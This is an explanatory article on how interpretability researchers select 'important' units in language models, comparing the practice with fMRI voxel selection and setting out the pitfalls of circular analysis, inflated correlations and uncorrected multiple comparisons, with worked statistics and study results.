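# Lessons from neuroimaging statistics for selecting important units in neural networks

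## How are important units selected, and why compare this with brain imaging?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work concerns large language models (LLMs), networks that learn to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. Researchers can read every number an LLM computes, but even a small LLM computes tens of thousands of internal values for each word it processes, too many to study one by one. So researchers typically score them all, keep the few with the highest scores, and report that these matter for some behaviour, such as grammar or arithmetic.

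Brain researchers have worked in much the same way since the 1990s. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to record a signal from each of many thousands of small blocks of tissue, then look for the blocks that respond most during a mental task. Over time they found that this method can make noise look like a real finding, and they developed safeguards. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the method, and some now run neuroscience experiments on language models with the original stimuli, so it is reasonable to ask whether they are making the same errors.

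### The procedure

Almost all current LLMs are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to its values. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this list the residual stream, and each position in it is one dimension. Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward block computes the activations of its neurons, often several thousand of them. Ferrando and colleagues reserve "neuron" for values inside the feedforward block and use "unit" for other individual values. For comparing studies, it is more convenient to use "unit" for any internal component that a researcher can score and select.

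The looser sense also includes the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to reconstruct the original network's activations from a much larger set of features. These features are the latents, and a constraint keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each latent will respond to just one.

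Whatever the unit, the procedure runs like this:

1. Record the activation of every unit while the network processes a set of inputs.
2. Give each unit a selection score, a number for how strongly it is tied to the behaviour in question.
3. Apply a cutoff, such as the top 1% of scores.
4. Describe the selected set: where in the network it sits, what it responds to, what happens when the researcher switches it off.

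Abstracts mostly report step 4. Which units get that far depends on choices in the three steps before it.

### The same steps in a brain scanner

Active brain tissue draws more oxygen-rich blood. An fMRI scanner detects this change every couple of seconds in each voxel, a small cube of tissue (often about 2 millimetres on a side) that holds a great many neurons. The signal from one voxel means little by itself because the whole brain is always active, so experimenters use contrasts, which compare responses to two kinds of stimulus that ideally differ in only one respect. They estimate each voxel's response to both and compute a t-value, which is roughly the difference divided by its uncertainty. Neuroscientists call a fixed contrast a localizer when they use it to find the same region in one person after another.

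The language localizer contrasts sentences with strings of pronounceable non-words ("las tuping cusarists fick prell"). Both make the participant look, attend and recognise letters, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard version with a faster one in 24 adults. In the standard version, a participant reads 48 sentences and 48 non-word strings, each 12 items long, at 450 milliseconds per item. The researchers then take five broad areas of the left hemisphere where earlier participants had shown language responses, and keep the 10% of voxels in each area with the highest t-values. Each participant does the task twice. The researchers use one run to pick the voxels and the other to measure their response, then swap the runs and average the two results.

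Neuroimaging researchers select voxels separately for each person because language areas sit in slightly different places in different brains. In *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022) overlaid the language maps of 806 people. They point out that the same location in a standard brain template can belong to the language network in one person and to a different network in another.

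AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, carried this localizer over to language models almost unchanged. Side by side, the two versions look like this:

| | fMRI localizer | LLM localizer |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | a voxel | a unit: one dimension of the residual stream after one layer |
| A trial | a sentence or non-word string on a screen | a sentence or non-word string as a prompt |
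| A subject | a person | a trained network |
| Stimuli per subject | 48 sentences, 48 non-word strings | 240 sentences, 240 non-word strings |
| Selection score | t-value, sentences over non-words | t-value, sentences over non-words |
| Cutoff | top 10% of voxels in each of five areas | top 1% of units in the whole network |
| Follow-up | response of the voxels in the other run | ablation of the units, then language tests |

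### A worked case: the language localizer in LLMs

The stimuli are the ones neuroscientists use, all 240 of each kind where a human participant sees a fifth of them. Non-words break into more tokens than ordinary words do, so AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every stimulus to at most 12 tokens. They then recorded the activation of each unit at the last token. For LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, that means 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units, each with 240 activations for sentences and 240 for non-words. The score is the statistic from Welch's t-test:

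$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_S - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_S$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the unit's mean activations for sentences and non-words, $s_S^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances, and $n_S$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of stimuli. Welch's version of the test does not assume equal variances. A unit gets a high score if it is reliably more active for sentences than for non-words. The researchers call the 1% of units with the highest positive scores the model's language network, which contains 1,310 units in LLaMA-3-8B.

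A high t-value shows that a unit distinguishes sentences from non-words, but not that the model needs the unit. To test that, AlKhamissi and colleagues used ablation, which means overriding a unit's activation, usually with zero or an average value, and observing how the output changes. They localized units in 18 models and ran the language ablations on ten, none larger than 13 billion parameters. They tested each ablated model on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test grammar, and on GLUE, a broader set of language tasks. For comparison, they ablated an equal number of units drawn at random from the rest of the network, with three draws per model. Scores below are averages over the three benchmarks, with 1% of units ablated.

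| Model | Units removed | Intact | Language units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 460 | 69.2 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 768 | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 368 | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 860 | 74.8 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 983 | 77.7 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,310 | 72.4 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 | 75.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,310 | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
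| Mistral-7B | 1,310 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 1,454 | 69.6 | 42.1 | 69.1 |
| Mean | | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

The average model lost 28.5 points without its language units and 2.4 without a random set of the same size. On BLiMP, where the model chooses between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence and guessing scores 50, Gemma-2B fell from 81 to 52. Given the words "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B without its language units produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with random units removed instead, it still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog. A much smaller lesion, one unit in 800, lowered scores by 12 points on average, though Gemma-2B lost 24 points and LLaMA-3.1-8B less than two.

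This is strong evidence that the selected units matter, because the effect is large, has the same direction in all ten models, and was measured on benchmarks separate from the stimuli used to select the units. It is harder to tell whether the units are specific to language. Some people with damage to the brain's language areas can still do arithmetic and reason, and neuroscientists rely heavily on that fact when they call those areas a language system. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show the equivalent in an LLM. Every task reaches the model as text, so a model that can no longer process text fails at all of them.

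The same method worked less well for other abilities. For theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what other people believe, the localizer contrasts 10 stories about a false belief with 10 about an outdated photograph or map. For effortful reasoning, it contrasts 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues found signs of specialised units for theory of mind in four of ten models, and for reasoning in three. In the other models, removing random units often lowered performance as much or more. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, answered 82% of false-belief questions correctly when intact, 77% after losing its supposed theory-of-mind units, and 47% after losing random units.

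In a more discouraging follow-up from the same group, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 LLMs and five models that also take images. Ablating the top 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than ablating random ones, and on a mathematics benchmark, ablating the least responsive units did the most damage. Ablating units selected by the arithmetic localizer even hurt theory-of-mind performance more than ablating units selected by the theory-of-mind localizer.

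Part of the explanation may be that ten stories per condition are very few for ranking a hundred thousand units. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, generated 100 new stimuli for every condition of four theory-of-mind localizers and did find causal evidence for theory-of-mind units. But having many stimuli does not guarantee a clean result. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, contrasted grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 points of English syntax, using 500 sentence pairs to select the units and another 500 to test them. Across seven models, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for random units. The drop ranged from 20.91% in a Gemma model to 0.76% in a DeepSeek model, where the localizer had apparently found little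 that the model depended on. The localizer still selected 1% of the DeepSeek model's units, because this kind of rule always selects a fixed percentage.

### Two other ways to score a unit

A t-test assesses each unit separately, while a probe uses many units together. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property of the input or output, such as whether a sentence is positive in tone, from the network's activations. In a sparse probe, training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, where $w_i$ is the weight on unit $i$. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the researcher keeps the units with nonzero weights. Training therefore both scores the units and selects them, with $\lambda$ controlling how many remain. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used such a probe to select fewer than 0.1% of neurons as predictors of hallucination,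 the production of plausible falsehoods. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) has since questioned whether that selection is unique. More generally, Ferrando and colleagues stress that a probe's high accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, not that the network uses it.

Intervention scores address that weakness by ranking units on what happens to the output when someone tampers with them. The tampering takes several forms. A researcher can set the activation to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or swap in the value it takes on a different input, a technique known as activation patching. Zero is the simplest choice and the riskiest, since it can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Testing millions of neurons one at a time would take far too long, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching.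 They run the network on an original prompt and on a slightly altered one with a different correct answer, say 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The score of a neuron is then

$$(a_{\text{altered}} - a_{\text{original}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ measures how strongly the network prefers one answer to the other. The derivative gives the sensitivity of the preference to a small change in the neuron, so the product approximates the effect of the swap.

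Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) scored neurons this way in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept the top 0.1% for each task. Because the score is an approximation, they checked it with actual ablations. Removing the neurons selected for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning or physical reasoning), but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This comparison is more demanding than one with random units because the control neurons were also important for some task.

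### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose that in a language localizer, one unit has a mean activation of 0.60 for 240 sentences and 0.50 for 240 non-word strings, with a standard deviation of 0.50 in both conditions. The unit may respond more strongly to sentences in general, or the difference may come from the particular sentences used.

The null hypothesis is that there is no real effect. Here, that means the unit's average activation would be the same for both kinds of stimulus if it were tested on an unlimited number of each. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Welch's formula gives t = 2.19 for this unit, and p is about 0.03. This difference is significant by the common convention that p must be below 0.05.

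Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, divides the difference between the means by the standard deviation, so here d = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, which most textbooks call small. With 10 stimuli in each condition and the same means and spread, d would still be 0.2, but t would fall to 0.45 and p would rise to about 0.66. With 24,000 in each, t would be near 22 and p would be tiny, though the difference would be the same. A tiny p-value can therefore come with a trivial effect if there is enough data. For the ablations of one unit in 800, AlKhamissi and colleagues report d = 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random ones, which conveys the contrast better than a p-value could.

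A false positive is a unit that passes the test despite having no real preference. With a threshold of 0.05, about one in 20 such units passes. A false negative is a unit that has a real preference but fails the test. If the true difference in the example is 0.10, a test with 240 stimuli per condition will miss it about 40% of the time, and a test with 10 per condition will miss it more than 90% of the time. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and only better data can reduce both.

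### The errors under suspicion

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that interpretability needs to re-examine its statistical methods, as neuroscience has already done. Its title refers to an fMRI study that found apparent brain activity in a dead fish. The problems it lists from neuroscience include standard software with inflated false-positive rates, correlations between brain and behaviour that were far too large because the analyses were not independent, and research teams that reached different results from the same dataset. Three of the underlying errors could easily recur wherever researchers select units by score. Researchers may measure an effect on the same inputs they used to pick the units, which inflates it. They may choose an arbitrary cutoff such as "the top 1%", which fixes how many units they report regardless of how many matter. They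 may also apply a threshold meant for a single comparison to a hundred thousand units without correcting for the number of tests.

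## What happens when the same data select the units and measure their effect?

Suppose a researcher ranks the units of a language model by how much more active they are for sentences than for non-words, keeps the top 1%, and then plots how those units respond to the same sentences and non-words. The plot will show a preference for sentences even if no unit in the model has one. Neuroscientists call this double dipping, or circular analysis, because it uses the same data both to select the units and to measure or test the effect in them.

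### Why the top scorers look better than they are

A selection score mixes a real quantity with luck. For unit $i$, write

$$z_i = \delta_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the true effect and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, both in units of the standard error, so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In fMRI the noise comes from the scanner and from the person lying in it. An LLM has almost none of that: run the same prompt twice and each unit takes the same value, apart from rounding. But the researcher's few hundred prompts stand in for all the prompts that could have been used, and a unit may score high because of the particular words that happened to be in them. That is the noise that matters here.

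A unit can score in the top 1% because its true effect is large, because noise raised its score, or both. Noise averages zero across all units but more than zero among the selected ones, because units with positive noise are more likely to be selected. When the same units are measured on new prompts, the new noise averages zero among them, so their average score drops.

The extreme case is easy to calculate. Take 10,000 units with no true effect at all and 100 prompts in each of two conditions. The scores follow a standard normal curve, the top 1% starts at about z = 2.33, and the mean score beyond that point is

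$$E[z \mid z > 2.33] = \frac{\varphi(2.33)}{0.01} \approx \frac{0.0267}{0.01} = 2.67,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. The standard error of the difference between two means of 100 prompts each is $\sqrt{2/100} = 0.141$ standard deviations, so the apparent effect is 2.67 × 0.141 = 0.38 standard deviations. On 200 fresh prompts, the same 100 units would average about zero.

A significance test on the original prompts does not protect against selection bias. Every selected unit has a one-sided p-value below 0.01 because the selection guarantees it. If the researcher averages the 100 units into one signal and their noise is independent, the noise falls tenfold and the combined test gives a z of about 27, far above the 5 that particle physicists require to announce a discovery.

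The size of the illusion depends on how many prompts there are and how choosy the researcher is. The table gives the apparent effect, in standard deviations, when all 10,000 true effects are zero. (It treats each unit's standard deviation as known, which is slightly generous to the smallest samples.)

| Units kept | 10 prompts per condition | 100 | 240 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
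| Top 1% | 1.19 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.51 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Single best | 1.72 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

Using more prompts reduces the inflation. A stricter cutoff seems more cautious but increases it. The theory-of-mind localizer that AlKhamissi and colleagues used had ten stories per condition, which puts it in the column with the most inflation.

The units might instead have true effects, some positive and some negative, with a spread equal to that of the noise (0.14 standard deviations when there are 100 prompts per condition). The top 1% would then show an average effect of 0.53 on the prompts used to select them and 0.27 on new ones. Most of these units do respond more strongly to the condition in question, and the researcher's only mistake is to overestimate the effect by a factor of two. In the earlier example, the researcher would have reported an effect that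 did not exist. Double dipping can lead to either mistake, and the circular result alone does not show which one has occurred.

### How common it was in brain imaging, and how bad

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) reviewed every fMRI study published in 2008 in five prestigious journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis that was not independent of how its data had been selected. Another 14% described their methods too vaguely to judge. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think the main claims of all 57 papers were wrong. They counted a paper if it contained even one circular analysis, however peripheral, and they could not tell how large the distortions were.

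They used a real experiment to find out how large the distortions could be. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. They then tested whether a classifier could tell which category of object a person was looking at, and which task the person was doing, from activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to objects.

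The researchers first selected every voxel in the area that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001, using all the scanner runs, including those later used for testing. They then trained the classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered runs. It was right more than 90% of the time for both category and task, where guessing would give 50%. They got equivalent results when they applied the same procedure to random numbers.

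The leak came from using all the runs, including the test runs, to select voxels. In random data, a voxel that passes a test on all the runs together is likely to have responses that happen to agree across odd and even runs, so the pattern the classifier learns from the odd runs also appears in the even runs. Once the researchers selected voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random data fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the category, which remained significant. The original analysis had therefore exaggerated a real category effect and created a false task effect, and both had looked equally convincing.

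That example used a loose threshold, as many labs did at the time, but the problem also occurs with a rigorous one. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this with a simulated brain of 18,000 voxels, in which a block of 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the block with the contrast A − D, properly correcting for the number of tests, and then used the same data to test whether the located region responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, so a sound test should be significant in about five of 100 simulations. This test was significant in 20.

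Condition A appears in both the selection contrast and the test contrast. A voxel at the edge of the region is more likely to be selected if noise happens to raise its response to A, and the same noise then inflates its difference between A and B. With equal numbers of trials per condition, on average half of the inflation in the selection contrast carries over to the test contrast. If a researcher used A − D to select the top 1% of the 10,000 units with no real effect, those units would also appear to respond more strongly to A than to B, by about 0.19 standard deviations.

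The distortion in the simulated brain was fairly small because most of the block was active enough to be selected regardless of noise, and because the selected voxels had to form a connected cluster. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that a scattered selection, which can include voxels from anywhere, is far more prone to overfitting, meaning that it reflects noise in the data as well as real effects. A rule that takes the top 1% of a network's units from any layer makes a scattered selection.

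Sorting has the same problem. In another of their simulations, they gave 500 channels random responses to four conditions, grouped the channels by the condition each had responded to most, and plotted each group's average response. All four groups showed strong and highly significant preferences. The same thing would happen if someone sorted SAE latents by the topic that activated them most and then plotted each group's average activation on the same texts.

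*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* (2019) describes a version of this problem in before-and-after comparisons. A population of neurons shows no overall change after a manipulation. When the researchers split the population by baseline activity, the quiet neurons seem to become more active and the busy ones less active. Some neurons were put in the quiet group only because their activity happened to be low when the baseline was measured.

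### When selection does no harm

Selecting units is often necessary, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept it provided that, when there is no true effect, the statistic used for selection is independent of the statistic used for the result. Choosing voxels by anatomy meets this condition. So does choosing all the units in one layer, as long as the researcher picks the layer before looking at any responses. The general remedy is to select on some of the data and measure on the rest, as Tuckute and colleagues did with their two scanner runs.

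It is riskier to use the same data twice and argue that the two analyses ask unrelated questions. A researcher might select units that respond strongly to A and B together (the contrast A + B) and then test whether they distinguish between the two (A − B). The weights of these contrasts are (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are orthogonal: multiply them pair by pair, add the products, and the result is zero. That sounds like independence, but the statistics themselves can still be related. If $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are a unit's mean responses, and the prompts are independent of one another, then

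$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar a + \bar b,\; \bar a - \bar b) = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A} - \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the unit's responses in each condition and $n$ the number of prompts. This is zero only when both means are equally precise.

Say there are 300 prompts for A and 100 for B, with equal variances. The mean for B is noisier, so when a unit has a high total by chance, it is mostly because of noise in B. If the researcher ranked the 10,000 effectless units by A + B and took the top 1%, those units would appear to prefer B by about 0.15 standard deviations.

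In fMRI, a balanced design does not entirely remove the bias, because noise carries over from one scan to the next. Noise does not carry over between separate prompts to an LLM. But the bias also depends on the variance within each condition, and a unit's activation may well vary more across non-words than across sentences, in which case some bias would remain even with equal numbers of prompts.

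Selecting units with a test that ignores the direction of the effect is also unsafe. Such a test keeps units with a large difference in either direction and discards those near zero, so a later test on the same data will find too many effects in both directions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues argue that researchers should show that the selection cannot have biased the result, even when nobody can see how it would.

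### The argument about "voodoo correlations"

A much bigger argument began the same year with *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009), which first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". Vul, Harris and colleagues had noticed that some correlations in social neuroscience looked too high. For example, Sander and colleagues (2005) had reported a correlation of 0.96 between people's proneness to anxiety and the response of one brain region to angry speech.

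Measurement error makes such figures unlikely. Even if two traits correlate perfectly, noisy measurements of them should correlate at only about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. Vul and colleagues put it at 0.8 or less for personality scales and 0.7 or less for fMRI measures, so the expected correlation is at most about 0.74.

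They collected 55 articles and emailed the authors to ask how they had calculated their correlations. Of the 53 who replied, 28 had correlated the personality score with activity in every voxel, kept the voxels where the correlation passed a threshold, and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

Vul and colleagues ran this procedure on random numbers, with 10,000 voxels and ten simulated people per experiment, and obtained very high correlations and good-looking scatterplots. They also used it to correlate the temperature at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks that passed a high correlation threshold had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

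One of their cases shows how selection can make regions look specialised when they may not be. Takahashi and colleagues (2006) had reported that activity in the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In a region of the temporal lobe, the correlations were −0.07 in men and 0.88 in women. But the researchers had located the first region by its correlation in men and the second by its correlation in women, so selection favoured only one of the two figures in each region. Random data could have produced the same pattern. It could also appear in a language model without specialised units if a researcher picked "arithmetic units" and "grammar units" with two sets of prompts and then compared the two groups on those same prompts.

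The journal published several replies alongside the article. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager objected that Vul and colleagues had misdescribed the method. They argued that researchers follow a valid single-step procedure, in which they run one test at every voxel in the brain, correct for the number of tests, and conclude that a correlation exists wherever the test passes. In their view, the correlation and scatterplot reported afterward only describe what the test found, and researchers draw no second inference from them.

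Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, also thought the attack was overstated. They felt that it wrongly cast suspicion on sound methods of inference and that its valid points were already familiar in the field.

Lindquist and Gelman (2009), in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, found the single-step defence compelling because, with a proper correction, the conclusion that certain voxels have a nonzero correlation stands. But they added that the reported correlation would still be "radically inflated". A correction for multiple tests raises the threshold for selecting a voxel but does not change the estimate for a voxel that passes.

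Vul and colleagues answered their critics in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009). They doubted that researchers treated the correlations as mere description. A 2005 paper that Lieberman co-wrote compared a circular correlation with an ordinary one and concluded that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in how accurately people sense their own bodies, against 16% for a personality questionnaire. That conclusion depends on the size of the first correlation, which the circular analysis inflated. Of the 78 correlations that Vul and colleagues counted above their ceiling of 0.74, 66 came from circular analyses.

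Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed low statistical power (a small chance of detecting a real effect) combined with a strict cutoff, rather than circular voxel selection. For example, a study could avoid circular selection by defining ten brain regions in advance by anatomy. With only 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.005, which allows for ten tests, a correlation has to reach 0.6 to pass. If the true correlation with some trait is 0.4 in all ten regions, each region has only a 13% chance of passing, and the correlations that pass average 0.69 instead of 0.4.

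Evidence from larger samples fits this account. Yarkoni describes two studies in which Gray and colleagues measured the same link between personality and brain activity. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.84 in the study with 14 participants, but the correlation was only −0.28 in the study with 53.

The two explanations overlap. If Yarkoni's imaginary researchers reported all ten regions, their estimates would be about right on average. The estimates are inflated when someone looks only at the regions that passed, because the same data are again used for selection and measurement. Power determines how much the selection inflates the estimates, much as the number of prompts does in the table above. Vul and colleagues compared the problem to the file drawer in which researchers leave their unpublished null results. In a circular analysis, the results left out come from tens of thousands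 of voxels within a single study.

Nobody in the exchange defended the circular correlations as fair estimates of the true ones. The defenders did have a good case that the correlations existed, provided the researchers had corrected properly for the number of tests, but Vul and colleagues showed that some had not. The size of the inflation remained uncertain. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford (2008), in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 when selection and measurement used different scanner runs. The variance explained fell from 66% to 31%.

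The size of an effect matters even when the effect is real. Lindquist and Gelman would expect significant correlations over most of the brain given enough data, because hardly any two things are exactly unrelated. This applies even more to LLMs, since prompts cost almost nothing compared with scanner time. With enough prompts, nearly every unit will distinguish reliably between any two kinds of text. The claim that a unit responds more to sentences is then weak, so it is worth checking whether the unit responds much more.

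Lindquist and Gelman also suggest improving the estimates, without setting any data aside, by modelling all the voxels together and pulling each estimate towards the overall average. The less certain the estimate, the harder it is pulled. In the example where the true effects were as spread out as the noise, the right correction is to halve each estimate, which turns the apparent 0.53 into the true 0.27. Real data would need a more complicated model, because neighbouring voxels are correlated, as are many units.

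This problem was known long before 2009. Vul and colleagues trace it back to Cureton, a psychologist who in 1950 built a test by choosing the items that best predicted an outcome, and then measured the test's accuracy on the same data. The accuracy was high even though the outcome data were random, and Cureton dismissed all such figures as "Baloney!"

### The same trap in neural networks

The main results of the LLM localizer studies avoid this problem, because AlKhamissi and colleagues and Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested their units on material they had not used to select them. However, any figure for how strongly the chosen units respond to the stimuli used to select them would be inflated. With 240 stimuli of each kind, the top 1% of units would show a gap of about 0.24 standard deviations between their mean responses to the two kinds even if no unit had a preference, so a gap of that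 size is not evidence of a preference.

Probes carry a greater risk. A linear probe on one layer of LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 weights, but the language localizer has only 480 stimuli. Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain that testing such a probe requires further data because, barring rare coincidences, a flat boundary can perfectly separate $n$ points in $n-1$ dimensions, whatever their labels. For example, a line can separate two red points from a blue one on a sheet of paper unless all three lie on the same line. The probe would therefore classify all 480 stimuli correctly even with shuffled labels.

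Researchers know this, so they test probes on prompts that were not used in training. But if they first chose the units using all the prompts, they have made the same mistake as in the decoding example. Suppose the noise in the 100 units selected from the 10,000 with no effect is independent. A crude classifier that adds up their activations and sets a threshold halfway between the two conditions would classify about 97% of the prompts correctly, including prompts held back from its training. Real units are correlated, which would lower the figure, but testing on the held-back prompts would still not reveal the mistake.

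*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) describes a related problem that separate test data cannot fix. Many researchers trained a probe to predict a grammatical property, such as tense or gender, from a model's internal representation of a word, and used the probe to rank the units by importance. They then gave the same kind of probe only the top-ranked units and took accurate predictions as a sign of a good ranking. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking, so it can be high with badly chosen units if the probe is strong, or low with excellent units if the probe is weak.

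To separate the two, they compared three ways of ranking the 768 units in a layer:

- *Linear* ranks units by the size of their weights in a linear probe.
- *Gaussian* assumes that activations follow a bell curve and adds units one at a time, always taking the one that most improves the probe's predictions.
- *Probeless*, their own method, uses no probe. It averages the representations of words with each value of the property (say, past and present tense) and ranks units by how far apart the averages are.

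They used each ranking forwards and backwards, added a random order, and tested all seven orders with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. The tests covered 13 grammatical properties, nine languages and three depths in the network, in 156 combinations in all. Most used M-BERT, a multilingual language model from 2019 or earlier that is tiny by current standards.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random units, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear probe did with the units it ranked highest. In other combinations, the Gaussian probe did so badly that the linear probe beat it even when using random or bottom-ranked units.

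Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorisation. Antverg and Belinkov also trained the probes on labels assigned to words at random, which a probe can learn only by memorising which word has which label. The Gaussian probe did too well on this task compared with its accuracy on the real one. When the probes used only a few units, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. With either probe, the top-ranked units generally gave higher accuracy than random ones, so the rankings had some value. But a researcher who tested each ranking only with the probe that produced it could easily have chosen the worse ranking.

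This differs from double dipping because the probe is used twice, rather than the data. New data would have exposed the error in the fMRI studies, but not here, because a probe that memorises words well or handles lopsided activations badly will do the same on new sentences. The remedy is to evaluate the ranking with a different probe, or without one.

Antverg and Belinkov saw another pitfall in the usual method, which is that a probe can find information the model does not use, so they tried the second option as well. They changed the selected units and looked at which word the model then predicted. Setting units to zero had little effect, and in an early layer they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 without changing the output. Shifting the units towards their average values for the opposite property worked much better. For Spanish gender in that layer, shifting the 50 units that Probeless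 ranked highest made the model produce the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, compared with 0% when they zeroed the same 50. In most of the M-BERT experiments, changing the units that Probeless selected altered the intended property more often than changing those from either of the other rankings, although Probeless had usually come last when they used probes to evaluate the rankings.

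## How many units pass by chance when thousands are tested?

When a researcher tests many units, some will pass by chance. This multiple comparisons problem arises before double dipping, which exaggerates the effect in units already selected. At p < 0.05, testing hundreds of thousands of units can produce thousands of false positives. The best-known demonstration is an fMRI study of a dead salmon, which showed apparent brain activity when the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

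### The salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an fMRI experiment on one dead, mature Atlantic salmon. The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what each person was feeling. They showed the photographs in ten-second blocks, each followed by 12 seconds of rest.

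They analysed the scan as many labs would have analysed a living person's. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels, and kept voxels that reached p < 0.001 in groups of at least three. Sixteen voxels passed, some in a cluster inside the brain cavity. They then applied two standard corrections for the number of tests. No voxels passed with either correction, even when the permitted error rate was raised from 5% to 25%.

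At a cutoff of 0.001, testing 8,064 voxels would produce about eight false positives on average (0.001 × 8,064). Sixteen is on the high side. One likely reason is that the researchers had smoothed the images, as is usual in fMRI. Smoothing blends each voxel with its neighbours, so false positives come in clumps, and requiring three voxels together offers little protection against them.

Many labs used rules like this, with a p-value cutoff between 0.001 and 0.005 and a minimum cluster of 6 to 20 voxels. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues object that researchers used the same values whether they were searching 15,000 voxels or 45,000. They also cite a simulation by Vul and colleagues in which p < 0.005 with a 10-voxel minimum almost always produced "significant" clusters from pure noise.

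### How many fMRI papers left out the correction?

The salmon scan showed that a common procedure could find brain activity where there was none. It did not show how many published findings were false, or that fMRI does not work. Bennett said the target was the "minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics" (Live Science, *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*).

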